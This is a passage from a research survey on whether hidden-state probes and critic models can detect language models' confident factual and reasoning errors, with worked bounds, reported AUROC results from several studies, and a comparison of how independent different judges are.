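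The researchers attribute the difference to the geometry of the hidden states. The states behind unassociated errors are similar to one another, which gives training a common pattern to use, while those behind associated errors vary as much as their subjects do. Refusal training complements the probe results because it changes weights throughout the network, whereas a linear probe can use only a weighted sum of one hidden state. But the training was light, with 2,000 examples seen once and only a small set of added weights to adjust. More examples might have produced better results.

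### A limit on any sensor that reads a hidden state

The argument behind these experiments applies to any detector that computes a score S = f(H) from a hidden state H. Whatever the function f, S can't contain more information than H does about whether the answer is correct, a result known as the data processing inequality in information theory. If a right answer and a wrong answer come from the same hidden state, they get the same score.

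Usually the states behind right and wrong answers would overlap only in part. Total variation distance, written d, measures how much they differ. It is the largest gap, over all possible sets of states, between the share of errors in the set and the share of correct answers in it. It is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they have no states in common. The AUROC then has an upper limit:

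AUROC ≤ ½ + d − d²/2

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves this limit for detectors of machine-written text, but the proof applies to any two distributions. If a detector flags a share x of the correct answers at some threshold, then by the definition of d it can flag at most a share x + d of the errors, or all of them if x + d exceeds 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct answers flagged, so it can't exceed the area under the smaller of x + d and 1, which is ½ + d − d²/2.

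For d = 0.2, the limit is 0.68, and the following example reaches it. Suppose 20% of errors come from states that only produce errors, 20% of correct answers come from states that only produce correct answers, and the remaining errors and correct answers have the same distribution over states. The best detector ranks an error from an error-only state above every correct answer. It ranks any other error above the 20% of correct answers that come from correct-only states, and ranks it above the other 80% half the time. Its AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.68.

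At any given rate of false alarms, no detector catches more errors than one that scores each hidden state by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the state when the answer is wrong divided by its probability when the answer is right. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) describes this result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A linear probe only approximates the likelihood ratio, and may do so badly.

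A low probe score therefore doesn't establish that the overlap is large. Solving the formula for d shows that an AUROC of 0.69 requires a distance of at least 0.21. LLaMA's probe also caught 60% of associated errors while flagging 32% of correct answers, which puts d at about 0.28 or more, apart from sampling error. These are lower bounds, and the true distance could be as high as 1. At that distance, a different classifier could separate the groups perfectly.

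### Hidden states almost never coincide

Taken literally, the distance is probably 1. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states at the last token. The proof covers standard text-generating transformers with smooth activation functions and randomly initialised weights. Two given prompts can share a state only for a set of weight values that random initialisation has zero probability of hitting, and training by gradient descent doesn't move the weights into that set.

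The researchers also looked for shared states in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and code repositories, compared about 5 billion pairs of states in six models, and found no matches. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their cutoff of 0.000001 for a match. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the states at all token positions in one layer, and it reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error.

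If every question in a test set is different and the generator uses greedy decoding, each question has its own hidden state and one answer, which is right or wrong. No state leads to both an error and a correct answer, so d = 1 and the formula allows a perfect score. An error and a correct answer can have the same hidden state when the generator samples several answers to one question and the probe reads the end of the question, as in the earlier example of Obama's birthplace.

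Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is not missing from the state. This is true of information about the prompt, but whether an answer is correct also depends on the world. One could build a perfect error detector for Cheang and colleagues' sentences by recovering the prompt from the hidden states, finding the person in Wikidata and comparing the recorded father with the model's answer. The detector would take only the hidden states and the answer from the generator, and all its information about the person's family would come from Wikidata. It would therefore be a critic that gets the question from the hidden states instead of the text.

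The claim that errors and correct answers share a hidden state can only mean that their states are similar and that a limited probe has trouble telling them apart. Cheang and colleagues found that a probe trained on 2,000 examples only weakly separates the two groups for people not in its training data. Experiments are needed to determine whether another probe could do better with the same training data.

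### Looking for a better reader

More flexible classifiers have not helped much so far. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.01. But these scores pool all errors, so they can hide changes on a minority of them. If associated errors were 16% of the total, as they were for LLaMA, a network that raised the AUROC on them by 0.06 would raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.01.

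In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) got a larger gain by fitting separate probes to different kinds of answer. They trained probes on hidden states in 12 models, mainly at the exact answer, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. If the probe's output changed, they called the case question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored. Question-anchored cases tended to involve popular subjects, and the models answered them correctly more often. For answer-anchored cases, the probe's output stayed nearly the same even when the researchers removed the whole question.

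They then trained one probe for each kind of case and a third to predict which kind a new case belonged to. All three read the same hidden state. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on four datasets, the combination beat a single probe by 1.8 to 4.4 points of AUROC. Combining two ordinary probes gained at most 2.3 points, so most of the improvement came from specialising the probes. An ordinary linear probe therefore leaves some of the readable information in the hidden state unused.

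Luo and colleagues tested a second method, which strengthens or weakens attention from the answer to the question before reading the hidden state, and it gained 2.6 to 8.9 points. Changing the attention produces a new hidden state, so the limit set by the original one no longer applies. The detector still uses only the generator and a few added parameters.

Neither method has been shown to solve the problem that Cheang and colleagues found, because Luo and colleagues did not report results for associated errors separately. The categories also differ, since Luo and colleagues sorted cases by whether blocking attention changed the probe's prediction, while Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how much it changed the generator's output.

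### Labels bring in knowledge from outside

A probe's training labels come from an answer key, so they can contain information the generator lacks. Suppose a generator is often wrong about people's mothers and usually right about their spouses. A probe can learn to rate answers about mothers as less likely to be correct just by detecting which relation the prompt asks about. If 60% of errors and 40% of correct answers concerned mothers, this cue alone would give an AUROC of 0.60. Such patterns could account for some of the 0.69 AUROC for associated errors, and the answer-probability and popularity baselines would not reveal this.

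*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof by Karbasi and colleagues that automated hallucination detection is impossible if the detector learns only from correct examples, but becomes possible once experts supply labelled errors.

This kind of outside knowledge is useful to a developer who wants fewer false answers, whatever its source, but it covers only the patterns in the training labels. Learning that answers about mothers are often wrong does not help a probe identify which of two answers about mothers is false. The pattern may also change with the generator or the type of question.

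### Three ways to be confidently wrong

A confident error can have a hidden state similar to that of knowledge. How much this similarity matters depends on whether the generator stores the truth anywhere. A confident error can have at least three causes.

| Cause of the error | Example | Is the truth available to a probe? | What else might give the error away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false belief learned in training | Most of the training text gives the wrong birth year for a composer | No | Patterns in the labels, such as a topic on which sources are often wrong |
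| A misleading association | The generator links a politician to the city where she worked, never learned where she was born, and names the city where she worked | No | Signs that the link is not about birthplace |
| A correct answer known but not given | The generator could rank the right city above the wrong one, but writes the wrong one | Yes | A low score for the answer it wrote |

False beliefs are the clearest case for the shared-state argument. Suppose the training text says that a composer was born in 1712, and the generator learns and recalls this like any other fact. Its weights depend on the training text, so its hidden state for the question is the same whether the composer was really born in 1712 or in 1710. A fixed probe that reads only this state gives the same output in both cases, so it can't be right in both. Outside evidence such as a parish register could settle the question,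 but the probe has no access to it.

*PARALLAX* (2026) reports results on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Output probability had an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing. The best probe, which reads how hidden states change between layers, reached 0.729, while several other methods that use internal states were near chance. This result does not establish that probes can detect false beliefs. Training text often includes both popular misconceptions and their corrections, so the model may have learned the truth as well. A probe can also learn from its labels what a typical misconception looks like.

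When a misleading association produces a wrong answer, the generator lacks the right one, but its hidden states might still contain a sign that something is missing. Geva and colleagues found that in correct recall, attention heads use the relation to select one attribute of the subject. If a generator names a politician's workplace when asked for her birthplace, that selection may have been weaker or less specific than usual. Tamoyan and colleagues' probes separated recalled facts from forgotten ones about the same kinds of entity, which suggests that hidden states can carry such a signal. A probe could then flag the answer without access to the correct one. The signal would have to be faint in Cheang and colleagues' data, since their best probe reached only 0.69.

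A probe has the most information to use when the generator knows the correct answer but gives another. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested for this with about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, songs' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the generator and added the true answer if it was missing. They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher.

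By this measure, a linear probe on the hidden states beat every score based on output probabilities in all three models. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B, and the 40% mentioned earlier is the average. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The comparison favoured the probe, which was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions on the same four relations, while the output scores were untrained. When the generator never produced the true answer, Gekhman and colleagues added it from the dataset. The competing answers all came from the generator, so the probe could have picked up on that difference. Ranking a list that includes the true answer is also easier than judging one wrong answer alone. Still, the probe must have had some usable signal about correctness, because using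 it to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy by an average of 12% in relative terms over greedy decoding.

Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations could include all three kinds of error: false beliefs, misleading associations, and wrong answers given in place of known ones. Their test shows that an answer depends on the subject, which is true of the first two kinds and may be true of the third. They did not check whether the generator could produce the right answer under another prompt, which is how Simhi and colleagues identify errors made with certainty despite knowledge.

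The average score of 0.69 isn't enough to determine the mixture either. Nearly every associated error could carry a weak signal, in which case a better reader might improve detection for all of them. Or 44% of the errors could be as easy to detect as unassociated ones, at 0.93, while the other 56% are impossible to detect, at 0.50. Detecting that 56% would require a source of knowledge outside the generator.

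## How many confident errors probes catch in experiments

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues found that models sometimes give wrong answers with high certainty even though they know the right ones, and that detectors based on the model's output miss many of these errors. Other studies tested probes on financial questions, mathematics and trivia, and reported AUROCs from about 0.5 to above 0.98. The range is wide partly because the studies define errors differently. Only one of them scores confident errors separately.

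### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another common set of factual questions. They kept those that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again after a preamble. One preamble was the child's request for help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, was about two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test. In it, Alice is the smarter student, and Bob answers the questions.

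The researchers discarded any wrong answer that might have been a synonym or other rewording of the right one, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. Most models still made more than 1,000 errors on at most 20,000 questions whose answers they knew, an error rate of at least 5%. For Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the model's certainty exceeded the threshold in 10% to 40% of errors, depending on the dataset, the preamble and the measure of certainty. If a fifth of errors are confident, a typical model in this experiment is confidently wrong on at least 1% of the questions it can answer.

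Unless certainty separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, some errors will exceed any threshold, so these could be chance cases. To test this, the researchers compared the confident errors under the two preambles using Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the similarity was 28%, against 5% for randomly chosen errors, so the same questions produced confident errors under both preambles more often than expected by chance. This is weaker evidence for a distinct kind of error, because a question that makes a model certain under one preamble probably makes it certain under the other, whether or not the answer is right.

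Instruction tuning made Mistral more certain of its errors. About 20% of the base model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion version, or slightly more so.

The researchers also tested three ways of deciding when a model should abstain: the probability of the first token, the variety of sampled answers, and the average unpredictability of the output. All three let a substantial share of the errors through, and sampling did worst. A stricter threshold would block more errors but also more of the correct answers that the model gives with low certainty.

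### Financial questions sorted by agreement

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, notes that Simhi and colleagues propose using probes against such errors, and tests probes on a different kind of confident error. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters read an excerpt from a company's financial filing, reasoned step by step, and calculated a figure such as a change or a ratio. The main test used about 6,100 questions from the FinQA dataset. The excerpt contains the facts the model needs, so the model usually errs by picking the wrong numbers or combining them wrongly.

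Each model gave one greedy answer and eight more at temperature 0.7. An answer counted as confident if all eight matched the greedy one to within 2%. Between 15% and 23% of confident answers were wrong. The probe was a logistic regression on hidden states two-thirds of the way up the network, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A second probe used hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The table gives AUROCs for confident answers only. The output signals were token probabilities and P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct.

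| Model | Confident errors, as a share of all answers | Best output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe on the answer did nearly as well here as on all answers, where it scored between 0.764 and 0.786. It also beat a classifier trained on all the output signals together by 11 to 16 points. When Wang removed refusals, the probe's lead over the best output signal changed by about one point or less, so refusals don't explain that lead.

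The baseline for these figures should be higher than 0.5. In a pilot with 800 questions, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it reached an AUROC of 0.625 because even an untrained network's states contain surface features of the text. The pilot covered all answers and split the questions differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model's training adds perhaps 8 to 14 AUROC points. Wang did not test a classifier trained on the answer's text, and such a classifier beat the probe in Villuri and colleagues' logic experiment.

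These AUROCs correspond to modest catch rates. Suppose Qwen3-8B answers 1,000 questions, about 190 of them confidently and wrongly, and a reviewer has time to check 200 answers. Checking the 200 that the probe rates lowest would catch about 76 of the confident errors (40%) and miss about 114. Choosing the 200 by P(True) would catch about 44 (23%), and choosing at random would catch 38. With the same number of checks, the probe catches 33% of Gemma's confident errors and 26% of Llama's.

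The results were less clear on TAT-QA, a smaller set of questions about company reports. The probe beat the best output signal by 6 to 12 points, but each model had only 44 to 74 confident errors, and for two of the three models the confidence interval for this difference included zero. Training the probe on one dataset and testing it on the other lowered its score by 7 to 16 points, which usually left it below the output signals.

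### Mathematics solutions with high stated confidence

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score for detecting a model's own errors. Models solved problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Qwen2.5-3B gave its wrong solutions an average rating of 4.55 and its correct ones 4.87. A logistic-regression probe on the last token of the solution separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.674 for the stated rating.

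In about 65% of the wrong solutions, the model rated its confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 but the probe flagged the solution with a score above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues give no matching figure for correct solutions, so the number of false alarms is unclear. In one example, the model calculates how much milk 52 cows produce in a week but multiplies the daily total by 30 instead of 7, a mistake that anyone reading the solution could spot. The model rates its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe gives the solution a 93% chance of being wrong.

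In cross-validation on 100 problems, AUROCs ranged from 0.669 to 0.977 across nine models. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest, and it scored 0.737 on 200 new problems. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.800 for Qwen2.5-3B on a set of 89 solutions.

Much of the 0.953 probably comes from detecting hard problems rather than judging individual solutions. The researchers also used the probe to choose among several generated solutions to the same problem, where detecting hard problems doesn't help.

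| Method of choosing among 12 solutions | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score from the probe | 62% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| A correct solution whenever there is one | 88% | 91% |

If the probe could separate right from wrong solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.95, its choices should have come much closer to the last row. The probe does detect something about individual solutions, since on the 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved only some of the time, the probe's error score averaged 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for correct ones.

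The mathematics probes also failed to transfer to science questions. When Yuan and colleagues applied them to ARC-Challenge, they got AUROCs of 0.54 for the 3B model and 0.55 for the 7B model. For the 3B model, a probe trained on ARC-Challenge itself also scored only 0.54 on new questions, so there was little signal to find. The 7B result is better evidence of failed transfer, because a probe trained on ARC-Challenge reached 0.69 for that model.

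### Errors that the researchers put there

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, report even higher detection scores, but for errors they inserted themselves rather than errors the model made. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and presented each as a conversation in which the model seemed to have solved the earlier steps. In some versions they made one of those earlier answers wrong, for example by adding 1 to the correct value or multiplying it by 10. Linear probes distinguished corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 for all the models tested.

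The same probes could not predict in which conversations the planted error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. Their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The models' stated confidence was no better. The models gave scores near the top or bottom of the scale, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low scores.

Neither probe result shows how well probes catch a model's own confident errors. The wrong number is in the text, and a probe can find much of the signal there without any reasoning by the model. Goel and colleagues found that a probe on the average of the token vectors, taken before the first layer, already had an AUROC of about 0.91. They did not compare the probes with a classifier trained on the text. However, a probe trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC of at least 0.916, so it was not just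 detecting one type of mistake.

The scores near 0.5 also come from an unusually hard test. The researchers trained the probes to detect corruption, and every conversation in this comparison was corrupted. They counted a wrong answer as a failure only if the model solved the clean version of the problem. Because the standard models solved 23% to 31% of the clean problems, many wrong answers did not count as failures.

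One intervention supports the distinction between detecting a corrupted value and giving a wrong answer because of it. When the researchers had the model regenerate the corrupted step, the share of conversations the probe flagged fell from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not rise correspondingly.

### Five million parameters against much larger judges

A more flexible detector can read more of the generator's activity than one hidden state. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces one called Gnosis. It takes the final-layer hidden states at every token and the attention maps, which record how much each token attends to every other token in each layer. It compresses both to a fixed size and feeds them to a small neural network that estimates the chance the answer is correct. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters and leaves the generator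 unchanged.

The researchers trained a separate Gnosis for each generator on its own answers to about 14,000 math problems and 40,000 TriviaQA questions, automatically marked right or wrong. They compared it with reward models, which developers train to rate answers, and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. The table gives AUROCs on 18,000 other TriviaQA questions.

| Generator | Average token probability | Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gnosis |
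|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B Hybrid | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Gnosis scored higher on competition mathematics, between 0.93 and 0.96 for the three Qwen models. It takes about 25 milliseconds to judge an answer of up to 12,000 tokens, compared with 930 for the reward model. But the claim that it consistently outperforms large judges is too strong. Gemini did better on trivia for the smallest Qwen model, and for gpt-oss-20B it did better on both mathematics (0.92 against 0.85) and MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions (0.78 against 0.75).

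The comparison also favours Gnosis, because it was trained on thousands of marked answers from the generator it was judging, and the judges weren't. The comparison shows that a small trained detector can replace an untrained judge for a particular generator, but not that the two catch the same errors. Ghasemabadi and Niu also don't report separate scores for confident errors.

The Gnosis results also show how much information a simple probe misses. For Qwen3 1.7B, a small neural network that read only the hidden state of the final answer token scored 0.86 on mathematics, 0.71 on trivia and 0.69 on MMLU-Pro, while Gnosis scored 0.95, 0.87 and 0.80. On trivia, Gnosis did almost as well without the attention maps, so most of the gain there must come from reading more positions or from the larger network.

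Gnosis trained on the 1.7B model also worked on the 4B Thinking model, scoring at most three points lower than when it was trained on the 4B model itself. Gnosis transferred less well between models that write in different styles, such as one that reasons at length and one that answers directly.

### Failures that another attempt would fix

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, asked whether detection depends on why the model failed. They collected 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For every wrong solution, they restarted the model from several points and let it continue 8 or 16 times from each. They then sorted the wrong solutions into three types:

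- a capability gap, where almost no continuation reaches the right answer, even from the bare problem;
- a solution lost at one step, where the right answer is within reach at first but almost never after that step;
- a near miss, where continuations still reach the right answer from every point tested.

The probe is a small transformer that reads the hidden states step by step and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. It misses a wrong solution if its final estimate is 50% or higher.

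| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost at one step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

Capability gaps made up more than half of the wrong solutions, and near misses were the rarest type. The probe therefore missed more than 70% of the 8B model's wrong solutions, even though its AUROC was 0.81 and its probabilities were well calibrated. This is possible because most of the solutions were correct, so a calibrated probe rarely gives any solution less than a 50% chance of being correct. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

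Part of the difference between types arises because near misses tend to occur on problems that the model often solves. After the researchers adjusted for the chance of success at the start, solution length, answer position and problem difficulty, the gap between solutions lost at one step and near misses shrank from 35 points to 12.5 for the 8B model, and from 22 points to under 4 for the 4B model.

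Which type gets the higher estimate also depends on how the probe is trained. With the 8B model, the probe gave a randomly chosen solution lost at one step a higher estimate than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, trained on the success rates of the continuations, did so 40% of the time. Both probes read the same hidden states, so the states contain enough information for either order. The probes also differed in other ways, so the training labels alone may not explain the reversal.

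A classifier using eleven features of the solution's text, such as sentence count and how often the model backtracks, had an AUROC of 0.77 for the 8B model. The hidden states therefore added about four points, less than the five-point minimum that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance for a meaningful gain.

### Why the figures disagree

The studies differ in what they mean by confidence and in what they ask the detector to separate.

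| Study | Measure of confidence | What the detector separates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Agreement among eight new samples | Right and wrong answers, among confident answers only | 0.70–0.77 on FinQA |
| Yuan and colleagues | The model's own rating | All right and wrong solutions | 0.67–0.98 across nine models |
| Goel and colleagues | The model's own rating | Corrupted and clean conversations | Above 0.98 |
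| Goel and colleagues | The model's own rating | Harmful and harmless corruptions | 0.47–0.53 |
| Ghasemabadi and Niu | None | All right and wrong answers | 0.74–0.96 |
| Subhnil and colleagues | None | All right and wrong solutions | 0.81 |

Only the figures in the first row apply to confident errors defined as wrong answers that a model repeats. A high rating is a much weaker criterion. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, agreement among five samples detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.823, so many of the highly rated errors must have varied from sample to sample.

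Wang's financial study finds that a probe works about as well on confident answers as on others. The failure-type study by Subhnil and colleagues finds that a probe is best at catching near misses, which are solutions that a new attempt could easily change. Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. Wang's AUROC compares confident errors with confident correct answers, while the miss rates in the failure-type study compare all errors with one fixed cutoff. A probe can give confident errors higher scores than other errors and still rank them below most confident correct answers.

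In Wang's data, a single cutoff for all answers misses a larger share of confident errors than of other errors, even though the AUROC within the confident group is high. When a reviewer checks the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that the probe rates lowest, the probe catches 45% of all errors but only 40% of the confident ones. About 300 of 1,000 answers are errors, and about 110 of those errors are not confident. The probe catches about 59 of these 110, or 54%.

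The two studies are only partly comparable, because a capability gap doesn't necessarily produce confident errors. A model that can't solve a problem may give a different wrong answer each time.

### Do calculation errors leave a trace that false memories don't?

One explanation for the uneven results is that a calculation mistake disturbs the hidden states, while recalling a false fact learned in training does not. The model recalls the false fact the same way it recalls a true one, so the error isn't introduced when it answers. When a model makes an arithmetic mistake, its later steps may conflict with its earlier ones, and a probe could detect the conflict.

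Several results fit this account. On the smallest Qwen model, Gnosis scored 0.95 on mathematics and 0.87 on trivia. Orgad and colleagues' probes also did better on mathematics than on trivia. Cheang and colleagues' probes scored only 0.69 and 0.63 on associated hallucinations, the group most likely to include false memories.

But mathematics errors are also easier to catch for detectors that don't read hidden states. For the same Qwen model, the uncertainty in the output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.79 on mathematics and 0.64 on trivia, a larger gap than Gnosis had. The Skywork reward model, which reads only the text, scored 0.90 and 0.84. Mathematics may offer more cues of every kind, including how hard the problem is and whether the solution rambles.

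A more serious problem is that most of the signal appears early. In the financial study, the probe that read the end of the prompt scored between 0.70 and 0.73 on confident answers, and reading the whole answer added at most four points. Yuan and colleagues found that the first step of a solution was nearly as informative as the whole solution, with AUROCs of 0.787 for the first step and 0.800 for the whole on their smaller set. Since a mistake can't affect the model's activations before the model makes it, most of the signal in these experiments must come from something else, such as the difficulty of the question or how well the model has understood it. Only the few points gained by reading the answer could reflect the mistake.

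Wang also sorted the wrong FinQA answers by type. In a computation error, the model's reasoning contains all the right numbers but reaches the wrong result. In a selection error, at least one of the right numbers is missing, for example because the model read the wrong year's column. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing confident errors of each type from confident correct answers.

| Type of confident error | Detector | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
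|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Probe | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Computation | Output signals combined | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Selection | Probe | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Selection | Output signals combined | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The probe detected both types of error about equally well. Its lead over the output signals was larger for computation errors only because those signals were worse at detecting them. This counts against the idea that computation errors are especially visible in the hidden states. The other half of the explanation remains untested, because both types of error start from numbers in the prompt and neither depends on a fact that the model stored wrongly.

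The failure-type study also fits poorly with a simple version of the explanation. If a mistake left a clear trace, solutions lost at one step should be among the easiest to detect, but the main probe missed about 81% of them for the 8B model. Given the second probe's reversed ranking, a trace may still exist that the usual training on right and wrong answers fails to pick up. The researchers also trained probes to find the step at which a solution was lost. For the 4B model, none of ten such probes beat a rule that guessed the step from the solution's length alone.

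The gap between the two kinds of error may also be small when the model is confident in both. Wang's probes scored 0.70 to 0.77 on confident calculation and reading errors, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 on associated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues used the hidden state of one token in the final layer, while Wang averaged hidden states over the whole answer at a layer where probes tend to do better, so the choice of hidden state could explain much of the difference between their results.

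The errors that Simhi and colleagues collected would be a useful comparison because they involve no calculation and the model demonstrably knows the right fact. If probes caught many more of these than of equally certain errors about facts the model never learned, the important distinction would be whether the right answer is available to the model, not whether it miscalculated.

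## How far a second model's errors are independent of the first's

A critic model can catch a generator's confident error only if it doesn't make the same error. Suppose the generator gives 50 confident wrong answers, and the critic normally accepts one wrong answer in five. If the critic's errors are independent of the generator's, it accepts about 10 of the 50. If the critic makes the same error as the generator on 30 of those questions, it accepts those 30 answers and about 4 of the other 20, for a total of about 34.

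### Four degrees of independence

The table lists four kinds of judge, from the least independent of the generator to the most.

| Judge | What it shares with the generator | What could make it disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on the generator's hidden states | The whole computation behind the answer | Patterns learned from labelled answers |
| The same model in a fresh context | All its parameters, so all its stored facts and false beliefs | A new prompt, or chance in sampling |
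| A different model | Much of its training text, and often its design | Different gaps in knowledge and different associations |
| A check against outside evidence | Possibly the source of the error | A document, measurement or record |

A weak second model may have little in common with the generator and still accept most of its wrong answers, because independence does not guarantee accuracy.

### Detectors that use only the generator

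Tan and colleagues sampled 15 answers per question from nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and called an error self-consistent if the model repeated it in all 15. On science questions from the SciQ dataset, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors became a larger share of the total. Some of these errors may be on different questions in larger models than in smaller ones. A larger model can learn the right answer to one question but give the same wrong answer every time to another, where a smaller model's guesses would have varied.

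The researchers then tested four kinds of detector on answers from four generators with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built two test sets with the same number of errors and correct answers, one whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors all varied. Their probe was nonlinear, a small neural network. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four generators and two datasets, SciQ and TriviaQA.

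| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Every detector did worse on self-consistent errors, for every generator and on both datasets. For semantic entropy, this follows from how the researchers selected the errors. The probe's drop is more informative, because the researchers selected errors by the generator's outputs and the probe uses the generator's hidden states.

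Still, the AUROC of 0.81 for Tan and colleagues' probe is well above chance, and above the 0.69 and 0.63 that Cheang and colleagues' probes reached on associated hallucinations. The comparison is rough because the two teams chose their errors and layers differently. Tan and colleagues did not compare their probe with a classifier that reads only the question and answer, so some of the 0.81 may come from the text.

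### The same model in a fresh context

Asking the same model again in a new conversation removes the influence of the first conversation but leaves the parameters unchanged. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each of six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge, in a fresh context, whether its answers were correct. On average over five datasets, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy was about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

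A lenient judge accepts many wrong answers, whoever wrote them. To separate leniency from a model's tendency to agree with itself, the researchers had all six models judge one another's 20,394 wrong answers without being told which model wrote each one. They then fitted a regression that adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's errors.

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than another model's, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If a judge would accept another model's wrong answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5. For the judge's own wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 would raise the odds to 3.48, or a 78% chance of acceptance, and a ratio of 8.53 would raise the chance to 93%.

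Part of this is a general preference for their own answers. In a follow-up with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own right answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the gap was about 18 points. The difference between the two gaps is 7 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 12), but much of it comes from one model, Gemma 4, and the average for the other five is about 3 points. So there is strong evidence that models favour their own answers, but weaker evidence that they especially favour their own errors.

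Seeing the proposed answer might have biased the judges, so Jin and colleagues also had the models solve each problem again without it. In the 1,503 cases where the original answer was wrong, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct, and about three-quarters repeated the error or were compatible with it.

Confident errors also persist when the prompt changes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 members of a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions, in 77% of cases OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the same option in at least 80% of samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every participant who ran them, though usually only two or three people ran each question, and they may have shared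 prompts. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options rather than their content.

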